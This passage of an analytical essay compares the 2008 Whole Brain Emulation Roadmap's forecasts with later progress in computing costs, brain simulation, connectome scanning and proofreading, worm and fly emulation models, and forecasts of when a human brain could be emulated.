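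Extended back to 2008, the roadmap's trend line gives about $25 per gigabyte, and the 2026 price is almost back to that level. Even level 3's 50 terabytes, which Sandberg and Bostrom listed as affordable in 2008, would now cost the whole $1 million budget.

The recent price jump comes from demand for AI data centres. Makers' revenue from DRAM, the standard type of working memory, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Prices may fall again once supply catches up, though not soon. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of smaller increases through the first half of 2027 and flat or slightly rising prices after that. The price before the jump is a fairer test of a long-run trend, but the Roadmap's forecast fails that test too.

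This reverses the order in which the roadmap expected the two requirements to become affordable. With 8-bit chips, level 4 now needs about $6 million of processors and $170 million of memory. Moving the data is also a problem. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed that memory capacity was growing much faster than access speed, which took 18.9 years to improve tenfold, so updating everything in memory would take increasingly long. They suggested using many processors, each with its own memory. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a similar imbalance in AI chips, whose speed doubled every 2.3 years while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four.

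### The largest simulations

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The roadmap describes the first such simulation, which Eugene Izhikevich ran in 2005 with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on just 27 processors. It also describes two smaller but more useful simulations on IBM's Blue Gene machines, by Djurfeldt and colleagues in 2006 and Frye and colleagues in 2007. The largest later simulations include an IBM run in 2012, a Japanese and German run on the K computer in 2013, and a model from Fudan University in Shanghai, published in 2024. "Slowdown" in the table is the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity.

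| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million, six compartments each | 11 billion | Blue Gene, 11.5 teraflops | 5,942 |
| Frye and colleagues, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | Blue Gene/L, 4,096 processors | 10 |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Sequoia, 1.6 million cores | 1,542 |
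| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 82,944 processors | About 2,400 |
| Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 |

The two Blue Gene runs provide a rough check on the roadmap's computing requirements. Djurfeldt's team used 11.5 teraflops, or about 1,000 FLOPS per synapse, a figure Sandberg and Bostrom quote without correcting for the slowdown. Running in real time would have taken 5,942 times as much, or about 6 million FLOPS per synapse. At that rate, a brain with 10^15 synapses would need 6 × 10^21 FLOPS. That is close to the 10^22 estimated for level 5, though the run had only six compartments per neuron. The same calculation for Frye's simpler neurons gives about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS, close to the estimate for level 4. Both results include any computation the software wasted, so more efficient programs could need less.

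Sandberg and Bostrom saw that the size of neural simulations is a poor guide to progress, because researchers choose the number of neurons to fit the computer they have. They also found too little data to extract a trend. They thought early emulations would probably run close to real time. The record-sized simulations since then have all run much slower, although teams that fill a machine's memory to set a size record aren't trying to run fast.

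None of these networks copies a brain either. Izhikevich's program generated its connections at random each time it needed them instead of storing them, which saved an enormous amount of memory but left nowhere to keep anything the network might learn. The IBM and Fudan models took their large-scale wiring from maps of which brain regions connect, and such maps can't show which cell connects to which. These networks can show that a computer can handle as many neurons as a human brain has, but they contain no individual's memories or skills, and adding more neurons would not supply them.

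Zanichelli and colleagues likewise describe the near-human-scale simulations on graphics processors as feasibility studies with simplified biology. They note that a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. The models that follow a measured cell-by-cell wiring diagram are about that size, because diagrams for larger brains don't exist yet.

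## Scanning brains and building models from them, as projected and as achieved

Mapping a brain's wiring requires images detailed enough to trace the thinnest branches of its neurons. The narrowest axons and the necks of dendritic spines are about 50 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) across. The workshop participants therefore agreed on slices 50 nm thick, with details of 5 nm visible in each slice. Electron microscopes could already achieve this in 2008, but only on tiny samples of tissue.

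### The scanning calculation

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain into voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Each voxel is 5 × 5 × 50 nm, so a brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.1 × 10^21 of them. (Elsewhere the roadmap gives 1.4 × 10^21, probably by mistake.) They assume that only a tenth of the brain needs full resolution, because a coarser scan would do for the interiors of cell bodies and for white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling. They then imagine 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 electron beams each, every beam reading a million voxels a second:

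1.1 × 10^20 ÷ (1,000 × 1,000 × 10^6) = 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about 3.5 years

Cutting the slices would take just as long. A prototype at Harvard could shave 10 cubic millimetres of tissue onto a tape in about three months. A thousand machines, each ten times faster than the prototype, would take 3.5 years to slice a whole brain.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are less certain. The roadmap offers no measurement to support the one-tenth assumption, and without that assumption the imaging would take 35 years. Nobody had a 1,000-beam microscope either, though Sandberg and Bostrom thought one could be built within ten years because the chip industry was developing multi-beam machines to draw circuits.

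### Microscopes since 2008

According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of data. At one byte per voxel, each microscope would read about 160 million voxels a second. That is 160 times the rate the roadmap gives for a single beam in 2008, but only a sixth of what Sandberg and Bostrom expected by 2018. At this speed, their 1,000 microscopes would need about 22 years to image a tenth of a human brain. A project with more money could make up most of the shortfall by buying more microscopes.

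Expansion microscopy, first reported in 2015, uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer like the absorbent in nappies, which swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve anything smaller than about 200 nm, but in tissue stretched twentyfold, that corresponds to 10 nm of the original. Fluorescent dyes can also show which proteins are present, whereas electron microscopes produce only greyscale images. But stretching tissue twentyfold in every direction multiplies its volume by 8,000, so a human brain would become about 11,000 litres of gel.

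### Tracing and proofreading

In 2008, people traced cell membranes largely by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. Software now does the first pass, but it sometimes breaks a neuron into pieces or joins two neurons. Proofreaders have to find and correct these errors, which has become the most laborious part of mapping a brain.

Proofreading FlyWire, the first complete map of a fruit fly's brain, took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Proofreading a newer map of a male fly took 44, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026). Both work out to about half an hour per neuron, close to the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons reports. A mouse neuron is much larger and can take 40 hours or more.

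This is why the Wellcome report put the cost of proofreading a mouse brain at $7 billion to $21 billion, and of imaging it at only $200 million to $300 million. Even the proofreading estimate may be too low. It works out to $100 to $300 for each of the brain's 70 million neurons, while Schons puts the current cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion in all.

Automation may already be removing most of this cost. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, was trained on thousands of checked neurons to recognise realistic shapes, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading about 80-fold, which would bring the Wellcome figure down to between $90 million and $260 million. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to trace by giving each one its own combination of protein labels,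 visible as a distinct colour.

Schons expects these advances to cut the cost of the first full mouse map to about $100 million in one passage and to "the low hundreds of millions" in another. The higher figure fits the costs above better. Multiplying the $100 million figure by 1,000 gives about $100 billion for a first human map.

No one has yet mapped a whole mammalian brain. The roadmap predicted a detailed connectome, including the exact connections within the cortex, "in the very near future". It also proposed a trial tracing parts of about 100 neurons through 10 cubic millimetres of visual cortex. Since then, a large American project has recorded the activity of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and mapped its wiring, but proofreading of the map is unfinished. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of that year's report, still lists imaging and reconstructing 10 cubic millimetres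 of mouse brain as a project that needs funding. The US National Institutes of Health is funding a scan of about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

### What an image does not show

Even a perfect wiring diagram would not contain all the information needed to model a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had good reason to call estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue".

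Some properties of synapses are visible in an electron microscope. Synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side mostly excite the next cell, and those with a thin layer seem to inhibit it. But some synapses are "silent" because they lack a particular receptor, and they look just like working ones. A neuron's shape is also an unreliable guide to how it fires. For one common type of cortical neuron, some studies had found a link between shape and firing and others had not.

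Recording a neuron's electrical activity isn't enough to determine its parameters either, because different mixtures of ion channels can produce the same activity. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that this might reduce the need to measure every channel. But the mixtures that produce the right activity are scattered among many that don't, so a modeller can't simply pick a typical value for each channel. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested combining electron microscopy with fluorescent labels for particular proteins, which is close to what expansion microscopy now offers.

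Inferring function from structure remains "an unsolved challenge", according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The best data for solving this problem would come from recording an animal's brain activity and then mapping the same brain, but such datasets are very rare. In one project, researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned its brain, after hundreds of failed attempts and at a cost of more than $10 million.

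Sandberg and Bostrom found no usable trend in neuron models because the ones they surveyed differed too much in design and hardware, and large ones had existed for only a few years. They assumed that models would grow only as fast as computers did, and suggested tracking the number of synapses a simulation could update each second. This rate measures speed, but a useful trend would have to measure accuracy, because a fast model can be wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the field still has no standard way of judging emulations, though the first benchmarks for predicting neural activity now exist.

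### The worm and the fly

The roadmap's boldest claim about its own time was that there seemed to be no obstacle to *attempting* to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. The computing power was available. A hobbyist's page, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), describes a simulation of all 166,700 neurons in the male fly map that runs 1.46 times faster than a living fly on a consumer graphics card. But the data were lacking, which the roadmap partly acknowledges by noting that the electrical properties of the best-mapped animal were still largely unknown.

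That animal is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring in 1986 and have since mapped nine more individuals, but nobody has emulated its nervous system, the simplest available. The best recordings cover only about half the neurons of a worm held still, for a few minutes. They cover less than a third when the worm crawls, because its body twists too much for software to keep track of the cells. Models with simulated bodies reproduce particular behaviours. One of the most advanced, BAAIWorm, can crawl but cannot learn, because its synapses never change.

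Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024, Philip Shiu, later a co-author of the 2025 report, and colleagues used a very crude method to turn the FlyWire map into a working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, positive or negative, multiplied by one constant that they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, signals spread through the network and produced a feeding response, with firing rates reasonably close to those in real flies. The model also reproduced grooming. But most of the simulated brain was inactive during these tests, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

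The fact that such a simple model works at all is good evidence that wiring determines much of what a fly does. It is weaker evidence that the same is true of mammals because, as Mineault points out, the wiring is very similar from one fly to the next, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) calls this the first animal with a working digital brain and credits it with 91% behavioural accuracy. A single percentage can't mean much for a fly that can't form memories. The neuron map also left out the nerve cord that controls the legs, so the animal's own wiring could not have determined how brain signals became leg movements.

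The male fly map, which includes the nerve cord, fills that gap. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it on 3 September 2026 as the largest brain map to date. Within days people were posting videos of the fly's brain playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most did not run from the senses through the brain to movement. The Beat Saber player had learned one song and made little use of visual input. Other projects added so much trainable software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered.

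The roadmap defines its invertebrate milestone as an emulation "with learning". No fly or worm model comes close to meeting that definition, or to showing that the scan preserved what the animal had been trained to do.

Models of the mouse brain cover only parts of it. One of the largest, according to the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, represents 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, about 0.3% of the brain's total.

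### From a shortage of computing to a shortage of data

Sandberg and Bostrom expected raw computing power and funding for automated scanning facilities to limit large emulations. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* concludes that the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

Part of this disagreement comes from different plans. The roadmap proposed scanning a dead brain and working out from the images how each part behaves. Nobody can yet do that inference reliably, so Zanichelli and colleagues make recording the activity of living brains a core requirement. Schons estimates that a complete recording would need 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. The best optical methods record a million cells about 20 times a second, which is 700 times too slow for the mouse and 860,000 times too slow for the human.

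*State of Brain Emulation 2025* says data collection has improved about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 40 years for the mouse and 85 for the human. Schons's figures for the 1980s and today imply faster growth, about twelvefold per decade, which would reduce these times to 26 and 55 years. Light also cannot reach neurons deep inside a large brain, so Schons expects modellers of mammals to rely on inferring activity from structure and molecules. The problem that the roadmap called hardest therefore remains unsolved for humans.

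Sandberg and Bostrom were more accurate about funding. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and more money would pay for microscopes and recordings.

### Forecasts for the whole chain

The roadmap did not combine its projections into a single date for human emulation. Sandberg tried to in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), by generating 100,000 random futures and counting how many had produced an emulation by each year.

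Each future starts with a randomly chosen level of detail, usually near level 5, and a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. The model then draws a curve for the growth of computing power, fitted to historical data, and finds when the budget buys enough. Serious work on scanning begins at a random time within 30 years and typically takes about another decade. The time needed for the neuroscience varies much more widely, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

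T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The results depend heavily on the computing curve. The table gives the years by which emulation has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving, assuming it ever does.

| Computing curve | 25% | 50% | 75% | Most often last to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, older data (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Levels off, newer data (version 1.2) | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | Hardware (56%) |
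| Exponential growth without limit | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Hardware |

Robin Hanson objected to the levelling off in the early version, where the cost of computing reached a permanent floor around 2040 and no project could ever spend more than $1 billion. Hardware therefore never became good enough in 51% of futures. He could believe that costs would fall more slowly, but not that they would stop falling permanently while still far above the cost of a biological brain, or that budgets would never grow with the economy.

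This is a strong objection, but removing the floor makes the forecast later. An exponential curve fitted to the whole history of computing misses the faster progress after 2000, so it predicts that the hardware will arrive later. The choice of data also changes which obstacle is predicted to be overcome last. Sandberg admits that the model largely combines his own guesses, and the neuroscience dates are based on almost nothing else.

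The order in which the required technologies arrive affects both the date of the first human emulation and how much it costs to run. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be cheap enough to run huge numbers of emulations at once for $1 million, a situation Sandberg calls "overshoot". If hardware comes last, the first human emulation would cost at least $1 million to run.

In a more recent forecast, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these dates optimistic and allows another ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, which could push the human date to the end of the century. The human budget also depends on mapping becoming much cheaper, since Schons extrapolates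 that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion.

In May 2026, the Allen Institute gave the same estimate of three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish, and "a few decades" for humans. This is hardly independent support, because its article is about the 2025 report, which Schons led and one of the institute's researchers co-wrote. The group is also trying to attract funders. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so even the optimistic date is for a generic human brain without any particular person's memories.

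### Whether AI will speed the work

The 2008 roadmap suggested that powerful AI could greatly accelerate neuroscience and so help with emulation. This has already begun in image processing, where AI is now removing most of the proofreading, which made up more than 95% of the Wellcome estimate.

Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process. Emulation depends on dozens of steps, and many of them involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. Expensive equipment and skills that take years to learn slow the work further. The male fly map, for example, took ten years to make, whereas 新智元 reports that a graduate student, Evan Smith, used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to put the fly into the game Minecraft two days after the map was published.

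That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because much of the decade went into proofreading that AI can now do faster. AI might also find ways to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which would reduce the need for recordings. But researchers would still have to test those inferences on living animals, which takes time however good the software is.

Sandberg and Bostrom also saw that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating brains. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make advanced AI safer, but has become less sure because AI is developing so quickly.
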